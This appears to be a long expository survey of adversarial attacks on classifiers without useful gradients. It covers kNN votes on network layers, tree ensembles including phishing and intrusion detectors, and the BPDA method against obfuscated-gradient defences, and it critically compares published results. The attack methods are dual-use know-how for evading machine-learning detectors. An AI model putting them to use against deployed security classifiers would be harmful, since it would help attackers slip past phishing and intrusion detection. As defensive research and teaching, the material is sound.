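Suppose 45 of an image's 75 neighbours are sixes and 30 are fives, so the shares p are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined loss is lowest when q equals p with 0.3 added to the winner's share and both shares then divided by 1.3, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. The copy exaggerates the majority somewhat but still shows that the vote was close. If it were trained on labels alone, it would learn to treat this image like one whose 75 neighbours are all sixes. Li and colleagues add that training only on labels would also make the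 copy more like the network's own classifier, since both would have the same targets.

The attacker runs FGSM or BIM on the copy's loss, and the gradient passes through the copy and then the network to the pixels. A single fully connected layer can form only flat boundaries between classes in the representation, whereas the true vote's boundaries are made of many small pieces. This difference hardly affected accuracy on clean images. The copy scored 98.75% on MNIST and the vote 98.98%, and the gap was also below one point on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST.

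### How much an attack on the network achieves by itself

Li and colleagues tested two classifiers with k = 75: a kNN vote on the last convolutional layer, and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN). For comparison, they also gave both classifiers adversarial examples made by running FGSM or BIM on the underlying network alone, with no information about the neighbours. The accuracies under attack were:

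| Dataset and attack | kNN, network attacked | kNN, AdvKNN | DkNN, network attacked | DkNN, AdvKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 44.48% | 15.28% | 54.90% | 28.08% |
| MNIST, BIM | 2.14% | 1.03% | 16.80% | 5.97% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 23.59% | 16.37% | 28.60% | 19.94% |
| SVHN, BIM | 15.26% | 9.28% | 17.90% | 10.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 23.23% | 11.87% | 31.65% | 24.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BIM | 5.82% | 7.54% | 16.28% | 12.88% |

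On MNIST, BIM on the network alone lowered the kNN classifier's accuracy by almost 97 percentage points, and adding the stand-in lowered it by about one more. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary attack was more effective against kNN than AdvKNN. The stand-in helped more against the DkNN, where it cut the share of MNIST images still classified correctly after BIM by almost two thirds. But the ordinary attacks' MNIST and SVHN figures for the DkNN probably come from the original DkNN paper, so the kNN results are the safer comparison.

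With FGSM, the stand-in cut accuracy on MNIST from 44.48% to 15.28%. This is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is, because ordinary BIM cut accuracy to 2.14%. The consistency loss mattered less than the stand-in on MNIST, where BIM left accuracy at 1.42% without the loss and 1.03% with it. The loss had more effect on SVHN, where it lowered kNN accuracy from 12.87% to 9.28%.

An attack that doesn't use the neighbours can do this well because the vote and the network use the same representation. To change the network's label, the attack has to move the representation into a region that the remaining layers assign to another class. Because the network classifies its training data well, most training samples in that region belong to that class, and they become the new neighbours. BIM keeps raising the loss within its budget after the network's label has changed. The DkNN also counts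 votes in earlier layers, where the representation has changed less, which is consistent with its higher accuracy under BIM.

The effect carried over when Li and colleagues tested the same MNIST examples on LeNet5, a separately trained network. A kNN vote on LeNet5's representation was 59.72% accurate on the ordinary BIM examples and 56.37% accurate on the AdvKNN examples. LeNet5's own accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 47.46% and 47.55% respectively.

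None of this applies to kNN on raw pixels, because it shares no representation with the network. Papernot and colleagues found that pixel-space 1-NN resisted most adversarial examples made for other kinds of models. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack left pixel-space kNN, also with k = 75, at 85.14% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.2. AdvKNN's 1.03% is for a vote on a convolutional layer, so the difference does not mean that AdvKNN is the better attack.

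AdvKNN's examples also had fairly high credibility, averaging 0.46 at a mean ℓ2 distortion of 3.0. The highest average in the 2019 tests was 0.376, at a mean distortion of 3.4. Rejecting all inputs with credibility below 0.5 would have removed 71% of one set of AdvKNN's examples, but also 48% of clean images.

### The ASK loss

The ASK (Adversarial Soft k-Nearest Neighbor) loss, from Wang, Chen and colleagues, needs no trained copy. Its guides are the K training samples of each class closest to the original input in the attacked layer. Let $a_c$ be the average cosine similarity between the altered input and the guides from class c. For one layer, the attack maximises

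$$L=-\log\frac{e^{a_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c}e^{a_c/\tau}}.$$

The printed definition has a minus sign before the cosine, which is presumably a misprint because it would reverse the attack. The loss is the usual training loss of a neural network, with average similarities in place of the logits. To attack several layers, the method uses PGD to increase a weighted sum of their losses, with weights that sum to 1.

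Writing $r_c$ for the fraction that class c gets in the formula, the gradient is

$$\nabla L=\frac1\tau\sum_{c\neq y}r_c\,(\nabla a_c-\nabla a_y).$$

Each term pushes the input away from the correct class and towards one other class. A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the classes most similar to the input. If the input's average similarity to two wrong classes is 0.80 and 0.74, the closer one pulls about 7.4 times as hard at τ = 0.03, but only 1.2 times as hard at τ = 0.3. Here, all K samples of a class have the same weight in its average, whereas in the soft nearest-neighbour formula the temperature affects the weight of each individual sample.

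In tests on one layer, a value of 0.03 worked best. Values 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger weakened the attack, but it was still stronger than AdvKNN and the 2019 attack.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also justify the loss with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They prove, with some approximations, that the mutual information between the altered input and its correct-class samples is at least log(C − 1) − L, where C is the number of classes. This supports a defender who lowers L, because doing so raises the minimum. It does not justify an attacker raising L, because the mutual information can stay high even when the minimum falls.

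### ASK against the other attacks

They tested the attack on DkNN votes in two blocks of layers, Conv 3 and Conv 4, of adversarially trained networks. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. With k = 5 and a budget of 8 out of 255 per colour value, the accuracies under attack were:

| Dataset and layers | 2019 attack | AdvKNN | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Conv 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
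| CIFAR-10, Conv 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |
| Imagenette, Conv 3 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 34.4% |
| Imagenette, Conv 4 | 56.5% | 44.9% | 26.7% |
| Imagenette, both | 58.4% | 50.5% | 34.5% |

ASK's lead over the better of the two other attacks is at least 13 points everywhere in this table, as the paper's abstract claims. The lead is smaller with half the budget. On Imagenette's Conv 3, ASK at that budget reduced accuracy to 55.2%, and the 2019 attack reduced it to 58.4%.

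The comparison omits the baseline that did so well in AdvKNN's tests, attacking the network and giving the resulting images to the neighbour vote. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 network and cut its accuracy to 31.65%, but they do not report how the DkNN classified those images. If the images transferred well, ASK's real advantage could be much smaller than 13 points. Adversarial training may change how well they transfer, so AdvKNN's results are not enough to tell whether they did.

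ASK was not always close to the strongest possible attack. On Imagenette's Conv 3, a version that used Euclidean distance reduced accuracy to 35.9% when it pushed towards all wrong classes, but to 29.4% when it aimed at a single nearby class. On CIFAR-10's Conv 4, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 only lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 36.0%.

An attack can be much weaker if the attacker doesn't know which layer the neighbour vote uses. Attacking Conv 3 when the vote used Conv 4 left 55.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a weaker result than that of the 2019 attack on the correct layer. Attacking both layers worked well without this knowledge, leaving 37.1% accuracy. Not knowing k mattered less, especially if the attacker guessed too high. Against a vote with k = 15, an attack with K = 75 left 41.6% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for an attack with K = 15.

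In 87% of failed attacks, all 50 nearest neighbours of the clean image had the same label, compared with 23% of successful attacks.

### Training with the ASK loss

The defence adds the ASK loss to adversarial training. For each training image, it makes one adversarial example that maximises the network's ordinary loss and another that maximises the ASK loss. It then trains the network to lower both losses. Searching the whole training set for neighbours at every step would take too long, so the defence draws the comparison samples for each class from a small batch. Wang, Chen and colleagues applied the ASK loss only to Conv 4, because this also protected Conv 3.

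They compared it with plain adversarial training and with adversarial training plus an older soft nearest-neighbour loss. They attacked the votes with ASK and the network itself with PGD, again with a budget of 8:

| Dataset and classifier | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | With ASK loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vote in Conv 3 | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, vote in Conv 4 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
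| CIFAR-10, vote in both | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, network itself | 31.7% | 30.9% | 40.4% |
| Imagenette, vote in Conv 3 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette, vote in Conv 4 | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette, vote in both | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Imagenette, network itself | 19.6% | 23.1% | 29.9% |

The ASK loss gave the best result in every row, though its lead over the older loss for Conv 4 on Imagenette is only 0.3 points. On both datasets, the gain over plain adversarial training is larger for the network than for any of the votes. Some of this gain may come simply from training on two adversarial examples per image.

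The accuracies for the votes were measured under the same attack that the defence was trained to resist. The paper also reports results for AdvKNN and the 2019 attack on CIFAR-10, but both left accuracy higher, so they add little as a check. It reports no results for a decision-based attack, which could have shown whether the training had only made the gradients less useful to an attacker.

### When the stand-in's boundary is in the wrong place

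A small example shows how a stand-in can mislead. Put ten class-A samples at 0 on a line and one class-B sample at 2. A 1-NN classifier changes its label at 1, however many samples lie at 0. The soft nearest-neighbour scores are equal where $10\,e^{-x^2/T}=e^{-(2-x)^2/T}$, which is at

$$x=1+\frac{T\ln 10}{4}.$$

With T = 0.1 this is 1.06, and with T = 1 it is 1.58.

At T = 1, an attack that starts at 0 and stops when the stand-in's label changes moves the input 58% farther than necessary. If it starts at 1.8, in class B, it stops at 1.58 and reports success, although the real classifier still returns B. If the real classifier used k = 3, it would never return B, so every apparent success from 0 would be false.

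The attacker should therefore submit every altered input to the real classifier and judge success only by the labels it returns. If the label has changed, a binary search along the line back to the original input can remove the overshoot. In the example, this shortens the perturbation from 1.58 to just over 1. If the label has not changed, the attack can continue past the stand-in's boundary. From 1.8, it would succeed just below 1.

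High agreement with the neighbour vote on test images is not enough to show that a stand-in is good. Most test images lie well inside their class, where almost any reasonable stand-in gives the right label, whereas an attack ends near the boundary. Li and colleagues report only the stand-in's accuracy on clean images. A more informative measure would be how often the stand-in and the vote agree on the altered images at each step of the attack.

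Testing adversarial images on the real classifier shows which ones fool only the stand-in, but it doesn't reveal those the attack failed to find. Running several attacks on each image and counting it as misclassified if any of them succeeds reduces the number missed. On Fashion-MNIST, combining AdvKNN with ordinary BIM in this way would leave the kNN classifier with at most 5.82% accuracy, and possibly less if the two attacks failed on different images.

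The exact attack for k = 1 on pixels is a stricter test. It found misclassified points within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for 78.25% of Fashion-MNIST images. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran ASK on Fashion-MNIST pixels with k = 5 and a budget of 60/255, or about 0.24, and the classifier got only 58.8% of images wrong. The larger k may explain part of the difference, and the exact programs as written also allowed pixel values outside the normal range. But ASK had more than twice the budget, so it probably missed many adversarial examples.

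## Decision trees and tree ensembles

Like a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree has no gradient that an attacker can use. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold and sends the input left or right, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. Most practical models add up the scores of many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately on random parts of the data, while gradient boosting trains each new tree to correct the earlier trees' errors. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

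An input falls into one leaf per tree, so the total score changes only when the input moves to a different leaf in at least one tree. Each threshold applies to a single feature, so the regions of constant score are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The nearest point in a box is easier to find than the nearest point in a Voronoi cell, because the attacker only has to move each feature that lies outside the box's interval for that feature to the closer end of the interval. The attack is still difficult because an ensemble can have an enormous number of boxes.

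### Two trees and five boxes

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, and two small trees. The first tree sends every input with x₁ > 6 to leaf L₃, which scores +3. It sends the rest to L₁ (−3) if x₂ ≤ 2 and to L₂ (+2) otherwise. The second tree sends inputs with x₁ ≤ 3 to M₁ (−3) and all others to M₂ (−1). The label is class B if the total score is positive and class A otherwise. For the input z = (1, 1), the boxes are:

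| Leaves | Box | Score | Class | Nearest point | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁, M₁ | x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≤ 2 | −6 | A | z itself | 0 |
| L₁, M₂ | 3 < x₁ ≤ 6, x₂ ≤ 2 | −4 | A | (3, 1) | 2 |
| L₂, M₁ | x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ > 2 | −1 | A | (1, 2) | 1 |
| L₂, M₂ | 3 < x₁ ≤ 6, x₂ > 2 | +1 | B | (3, 2) | 2.24 |
| L₃, M₂ | x₁ > 6 | +2 | B | (6, 1) | 5 |

The sixth combination, L₃ with M₁, is empty because x₁ can't be both above 6 and at most 3. The minimum perturbation therefore has length 2.24 and takes z just past the corner (3, 2).

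The gradient at z is zero. An attacker who estimates it by raising each feature by 0.001 compares −6 with −6 and also gets zero. Raising x₂ by 1.5 would cross a threshold and gain 5, but raising x₁ by 1.5 would gain nothing. The step size needed differs between features, and an attacker who has the model can read it off the thresholds.

### An exact program and its cost

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that even finding an input with a positive score, at any distance from the original, is NP-complete for tree ensembles. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions does. A feature above 0.5 represents a true variable, and each clause becomes a tree. The leaf reached when all three conditions fail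 scores minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf scores +1. A single failed clause therefore makes the total negative, so the total is positive only when every clause holds. An algorithm that always found positive scores quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is a worst case, and trained ensembles may be much easier to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for the nearest adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example, let p₃, p₆ and q₂ equal 1 if x₁ ≤ 3, x₁ ≤ 6 and x₂ ≤ 2 respectively, and 0 if not. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The squared distance from z is then

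$$26-21\,p_6-4\,p_3-q_2,$$

and the solver minimises it subject to

$$-3L_1+2L_2+3L_3-3M_1-M_2>0,$$
$$p_3\le p_6,\quad L_1+L_2+L_3=1,\quad L_1+L_2=p_6,\quad L_1\le q_2\le 1-L_2,\quad M_1=p_3=1-M_2.$$

The first line requires class B. The other lines keep the thresholds consistent with each other and with the leaves. The best solution has p₆ = 1 and p₃ = q₂ = 0, which gives a squared distance of 5, or a distance of about 2.24.

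Kantchelian and colleagues used the program on ensembles that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes in MNIST. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees and an error of 0.25%, and their random forest had 80 trees and an error of 0.20%. On 100 images that all their models classified correctly, fooling the tree ensembles took the smallest perturbations in every norm. The comparison with the linear models is fair, because they solved those exactly too. But they used approximate attacks on a neural network and a support vector machine, so part of the trees' apparent disadvantage against these two models could come from the weaker attacks.

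Solving time limits the method. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, still use the same program, with an open-source solver, on random forests of 5 to 125 trees. Solving time grew exponentially or as a high-degree polynomial in both the depth and the number of trees. They also measured the perturbation size needed to fool a forest on 10% of the samples it otherwise classifies correctly. On the larger or more complex datasets, this size fell as the trees got deeper, but once a forest had enough trees, adding more made little difference.

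### Finite differences that jump to the next threshold

For a faster attack, Kantchelian and colleagues used the ℓ0 norm, the number of features changed. Their algorithm repeatedly makes the single-feature change that raises the score most. To find that change, it walks down every tree and records which feature would have to change, and by how much, to reach each node. It abandons a branch once reaching it would require changing two features, so it visits each node at most once. Then it adds up the gains over all the trees.

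At z = (1, 1), raising x₂ above 2 gains 5, raising x₁ above 3 gains 2 and raising x₁ above 6 gains 8. Only the last change makes the total positive, so the attack makes that change. Changing only one feature gives the lowest possible ℓ0 norm, but the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is 5, more than twice the minimum.

The effect of their defence also depended on the norm. In each of 1,000 rounds of boosting, they attacked all 11,876 training images with the fast algorithm, allowing 28 changed pixels, and trained the next tree on the original and altered images together. The hardened model was harder to fool in the ℓ0 norm than any other model they tested, but easier to fool than the original boosted model in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The solver did not finish on the hardened model, so they report the smallest perturbation it found within an hour. A smaller one may exist, so the ℓ0 gain could be an overestimate,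 but the losses in the other norms could only be greater.

### Locating the boundary from labels alone

Decision-based attacks avoid the flat score by working at the boundary, where the label changes. HopSkipJump starts from any misclassified input and uses binary search along the line to the original input to find a point on the boundary. It then tries many small random displacements from that point, reverses those that give the correct label, and averages them all to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, further into the wrong class, searches back towards the original input and repeats. Sign-OPT, another decision-based attack, measures the distance to the boundary along a given direction and gradually changes the direction to shorten that distance.

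HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT can both get stuck at the corners of a tree ensemble's boundary. Suppose HopSkipJump reaches (6, 1) in the example. The boundary there is vertical, so the attack steps right, and the search back towards z ends at (6, 1) again. For Sign-OPT, turning the direction by less than about 11 degrees only increases the distance to the boundary from 5 towards 5.10. The point (3, 2) on the same boundary is much closer to z, but an attack that follows the boundary has to move away from z before it can get closer.

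### Boxes that contain training samples

Yang and colleagues' exact region-based attack is fast on a single tree because it searches only one box per leaf. In an ensemble, each box corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Yang and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of five, which allows up to 32 leaves per tree, so ten trees can have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Most of these are empty, but checking them all is impractical. For random forests, they therefore used their shortcut and searched only the boxes of the 100 nearest training samples with another label.

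Their tests on MNIST ones and sevens, again with 25 derived features in place of pixels, gave these mean ℓ∞ norms:

| Attack | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Older heuristic by Papernot and colleagues | 0.219 | – |
| Decision-based attack | 0.171 | 0.250 |
| Region-based, exact | 0.123 | – |
| Region-based, 100 boxes | – | 0.250 |

On the single tree, the decision-based attack's perturbations were 39% longer than the minimum. Across all nine datasets, the excess ranged from about 30% to 100%. On forests, the shortcut did better than the decision-based attack on five datasets, did worse on three, and tied on MNIST. These similar results are poor evidence that either attack came close to the minimum on forests, because the decision-based attack was far from it on single trees and Yang and colleagues had no exact result for forests to check against.

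Their defence results for single trees are more reliable because they used the exact attack to measure them. Adversarial pruning, which removes training samples until the classes are well separated, multiplied the minimum perturbation by 1.19 to 4.51. Robust splitting, an earlier defence that accounts for an attacker when choosing each threshold, multiplied it by 1.09 to 5.86. Pruning did better on six datasets, but on MNIST its factor was only 1.32, against 3.97 for robust splitting. For forests, measured with the shortcut, the factors were 1.04 to 3.59 for pruning and 0.92 to 1.92 for robust splitting.

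### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search the combinations of leaves directly. Their attack works as follows:

1. It draws 20 random misclassified inputs and moves each towards the original input by binary search.
2. From each, it finds the current box and the point of that box closest to the original.
3. It picks out the trees whose leaves have a wall at that point. Only these trees keep the input from moving closer.
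4. For each such tree, it intersects the boxes of all the other trees' leaves and lists the tree's own leaves that overlap the result. Replacing the current leaf with any of these gives another box that really exists.
5. It moves to the closest of these boxes that still has a wrong label, and stops when none is closer than the current one.

In the example, the point (6, 1) falls in leaves L₃ and M₂ and lies on the edge of L₃ only. M₂, the second tree's leaf, covers x₁ > 3 and so overlaps both L₁ and L₂. Replacing L₃ with L₁ would restore class A, but replacing it with L₂ keeps class B and shortens the distance from 5 to 2.24. The attack therefore jumps across the stretch of boundary that stops HopSkipJump. At (3, 2) no single change of leaf improves the result, so the search ends there, at the true minimum.

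A search like this can still stop too early if two trees have to change together. Zhang and colleagues therefore shift about a tenth of the features at random when the search stalls, and continue if that leads to a better example within 300 tries.

An attack on kNN that uses guide samples relies on a smooth loss that only approximates the vote and on a distance threshold that goes out of date as the input moves. A leaf search on a tree ensemble uses the exact distance and label of every candidate box, and it needs no training data because the trees store their own thresholds. However, it has no continuous direction to follow, and it depends on a good box being one change away from the current one.

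### How close the leaf search comes

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on boosted trees trained on all ten MNIST digits, with 200 trees per class. The Cube attack in this comparison moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of an ℓ∞ budget and keeps the change if it lowers the model's margin.

| Attack | Mean ℓ∞ norm | Mean ℓ2 norm | Seconds per image (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based shortcut | 0.983 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
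| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 1.20 | 3.70 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 1.45 | varied |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.310 | 4.42 |
| Leaf search | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.24 |
| Exact program | 0.014 | 0.043 | 375 |

The leaf search took less than a thousandth of the exact program's time, but its ℓ∞ perturbations were about twice as large as necessary. The exact ℓ∞ average covers only 50 images because the exact program is so slow. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training samples, the leaf search matched the exact ℓ∞ average to three decimals in 0.036 seconds, while the exact program took 52 minutes. On random forests, the mean ℓ2 norm of the leaf search's perturbations was within 7% of the minimum on all nine datasets.

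The region-based shortcut did far worse here than in Yang and colleagues' tests. With hundreds of trees and 784 pixels, the box around a training image is probably so small that its nearest point is almost the training image itself. An ℓ∞ norm of 0.983 fits this explanation, since it means some pixel changes almost completely from black to white or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues also compared different moves with the random shifts switched off. On MNIST, moving one feature at a time across its nearest threshold gave a mean ℓ2 perturbation norm of 0.229, and changing one leaf at a time gave 0.108. A broader search that tried every leaf of every tree reached 0.081 but took more than 20 times as long. Switching the random shifts on reduced the leaf search's norm by a third, to 0.072. Most of the improvement over single-feature moves therefore came from the leaf moves.

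The exact mean minimum ℓ2 norm for these trees, 0.043, is about 1/35 of the 1.491 that Wang, Liu and colleagues found for 1-NN on MNIST. Changing a single pixel by 11 of its 255 grey levels has a norm of 0.043. The trees are probably less robust because they test pixels individually, so a tiny change can move a pixel over a threshold, whereas 1-NN adds up differences over the whole image. With Sign-OPT alone, the estimate for the trees would have been 1.20, and they would have looked almost as robust as 1-NN.

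Robust splitting raised the trees' exact minimum perturbation to 0.670 in ℓ2 and 0.270 in ℓ∞. On this hardened model, the mean ℓ∞ norm was 0.296 for the Cube attack and 0.290 for the leaf search, so most of the leaf search's advantage in that norm disappeared. It remained clearly better in ℓ2, with a mean of 0.932 compared with 1.33 for Cube, although Cube isn't designed to minimise that norm.

### Recent tests on network security data

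Two studies from 2026 attack tree ensembles that detect phishing pages or hostile network traffic, and they come to very different conclusions. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compares three black-box attacks on random forests and XGBoost. ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the model's loss. Square Attack makes random changes to groups of features and keeps those that increase the loss. The third is HopSkipJump. The researchers allowed every feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the accuracy over ten budgets from 0 to that limit:

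| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15, forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
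| HIKARI-2021, forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Phishing describes web pages, and the other three datasets describe network traffic. Square Attack did best in all eight cases. ZOO barely affected XGBoost on three datasets, as one would expect if most of its estimated differences are zero. (For the forest on UNSW-NB15, the paper's text gives 0.949 under ZOO, not the 0.806 in its results table.)

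A lack of queries can't explain ZOO's failure. At each budget it used 220 to 1,680 queries, depending on the number of features, while Square Attack used only 150. On the phishing data, re-estimating the gradient 200 times instead of 20 made no difference to XGBoost's score. However, neither of the researchers' two tests of ZOO's settings varied the distance between the points it compares, which determines whether it can detect a change in the model's output across a threshold.

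HopSkipJump's lower ranking is less certain. The researchers used only 20 random samples per boundary estimate and tested it on 120 inputs instead of 300, whereas Zhang and colleagues' runs used 100 to 632 queries per iteration. They describe Square Attack's results as the models' true vulnerability, but they ran neither the leaf search nor the exact program, so the models could be more vulnerable than those results show. However, the attacks changed each feature independently, so some of the altered records describe traffic that could not exist, for example because their byte and packet counts are inconsistent. A real attacker may therefore have fewer options.

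The researchers then retrained the models with extra examples from Square Attack, equal to a quarter of the training set. XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 0.184 to 0.340, but the phishing forest dropped from 0.769 to 0.720. Most of these gains are against the attack that supplied the training examples, and Kantchelian and colleagues' experience with the ℓ0 norm shows why that is a weak test. XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 provides some evidence of a broader effect, since its score also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO.

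*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports far more robust trees on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, another collection of network traffic. After SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one feature at a time, a random forest still detected 99.8% of hostile traffic and XGBoost 99.3%, at the largest budget, 0.5. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted interval, so it can miss a box that lies between them. The researchers therefore solved Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program for both models and confirmed that they were robust within the permitted perturbations. They had not expected this result, and the exact search does not explain it. The two studies differ in their data and in the changes they permit, so their results don't contradict each other, but only the 2026 study can rule out a weak attack as the reason for high accuracy.

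## Neural networks with a non-differentiable step

A tree ensemble has no useful derivative anywhere, but many neural networks are differentiable except for one step. That step might round the pixel values, compress the image or keep only the strongest activations in a layer. Like a neighbour vote placed after a network, it can make the whole gradient zero. An attacker can still use the derivatives of the rest of the network by running the real step in the forward pass and substituting the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass.

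Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They broke most of the defences they examined, using this method against some and other methods against others.

### Recognising a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and they describe three causes.

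A non-differentiable or numerically unstable operation can leave the gradient missing or wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that takes the exponential of each of its scores and then the logarithm of the result. The two operations cancel mathematically but make the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them was enough to break the defence.

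Random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, make the gradient different on each run. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

In a long loop of computations, the product of the derivatives can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by rewriting the problem in other variables.

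Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an evaluation suffers from masking:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

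A white-box attack that works properly should not produce any of these results. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should do at least as well.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports two of these signs in ResNet-20, a standard image network, when it is used to read marks on ballots. With a budget of 255 out of 255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be 0%, but it was still 16% under one iterative attack. On one dataset, the one-step FGSM attack reduced accuracy to 0%, but none of the iterative attacks did.

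### The real operation forwards, a smooth one backwards

Suppose the classifier is f(g(x)), where f is a differentiable network and g is the step without a useful derivative. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) computes g(x) and f(g(x)) exactly, but uses the derivative of a smooth function similar to g when it computes the gradient. If g returns something close to its input, the simplest choice is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximate gradient is then the gradient of f, taken at g(x):

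$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

As an example, take an image with one pixel x between 0 and 1. Let g round x to the nearest quarter, let the network's score be f(u) = u² − 0.3, and let the label be class B if the score is positive and class A otherwise. The attack starts at x = 0.30 and moves x by 0.2 times the derivative at each step:

| x | g(x) | Score | True derivative | BPDA derivative |
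|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.2375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.2625 | 0 | – |

The true derivative would leave x at 0.30, but with BPDA the attack reaches class B after three steps. The second step leaves the score unchanged because 0.40 and 0.60 both round to 0.50, but the BPDA derivative still points towards class B. A binary search back towards 0.30 then finds the boundary at 0.625, where the rounded value changes to 0.75.

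The forward pass has to use the real operation. If the attacker removed the rounding altogether, the score would become positive at about 0.548 and the attack would stop, but the real classifier rounds 0.548 to 0.50 and still returns class A. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes either failed completely or was many times less effective.

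### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested the defences in all nine papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Because the researchers included every paper that met their criteria, this is good evidence of how common the problem was at the time.

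For some of the defences, the accuracies before and after were:

| Defence | Dataset | Original tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| … with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the k-th entry with the ramp

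$$\min\big(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1\big).$$

They write that rounding the ramp down gives the original encoding, but it has to be rounded up. At 0.66, the ramp has a slope of 1 for the six entries that are on and 0 for the rest. This is a crude guide, because if the pixel becomes brighter, the next entry to change is the seventh, whose slope is 0. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1% at half the original budget.

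Adding the encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust, since adversarial training alone kept just under 50% accuracy at the same budget. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. There was already a sign in the original tests that the white-box attack was weak, because it left accuracy at 80% while adversarial examples made on another network cut it to 67%.

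The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values as in the example above. BPDA with the identity function was enough to attack JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. EOT alone was enough for cropping, and two transformations that rebuild the image with some randomness required both methods.

The two remaining papers both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracies they claimed.

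### Keeping only the largest activations

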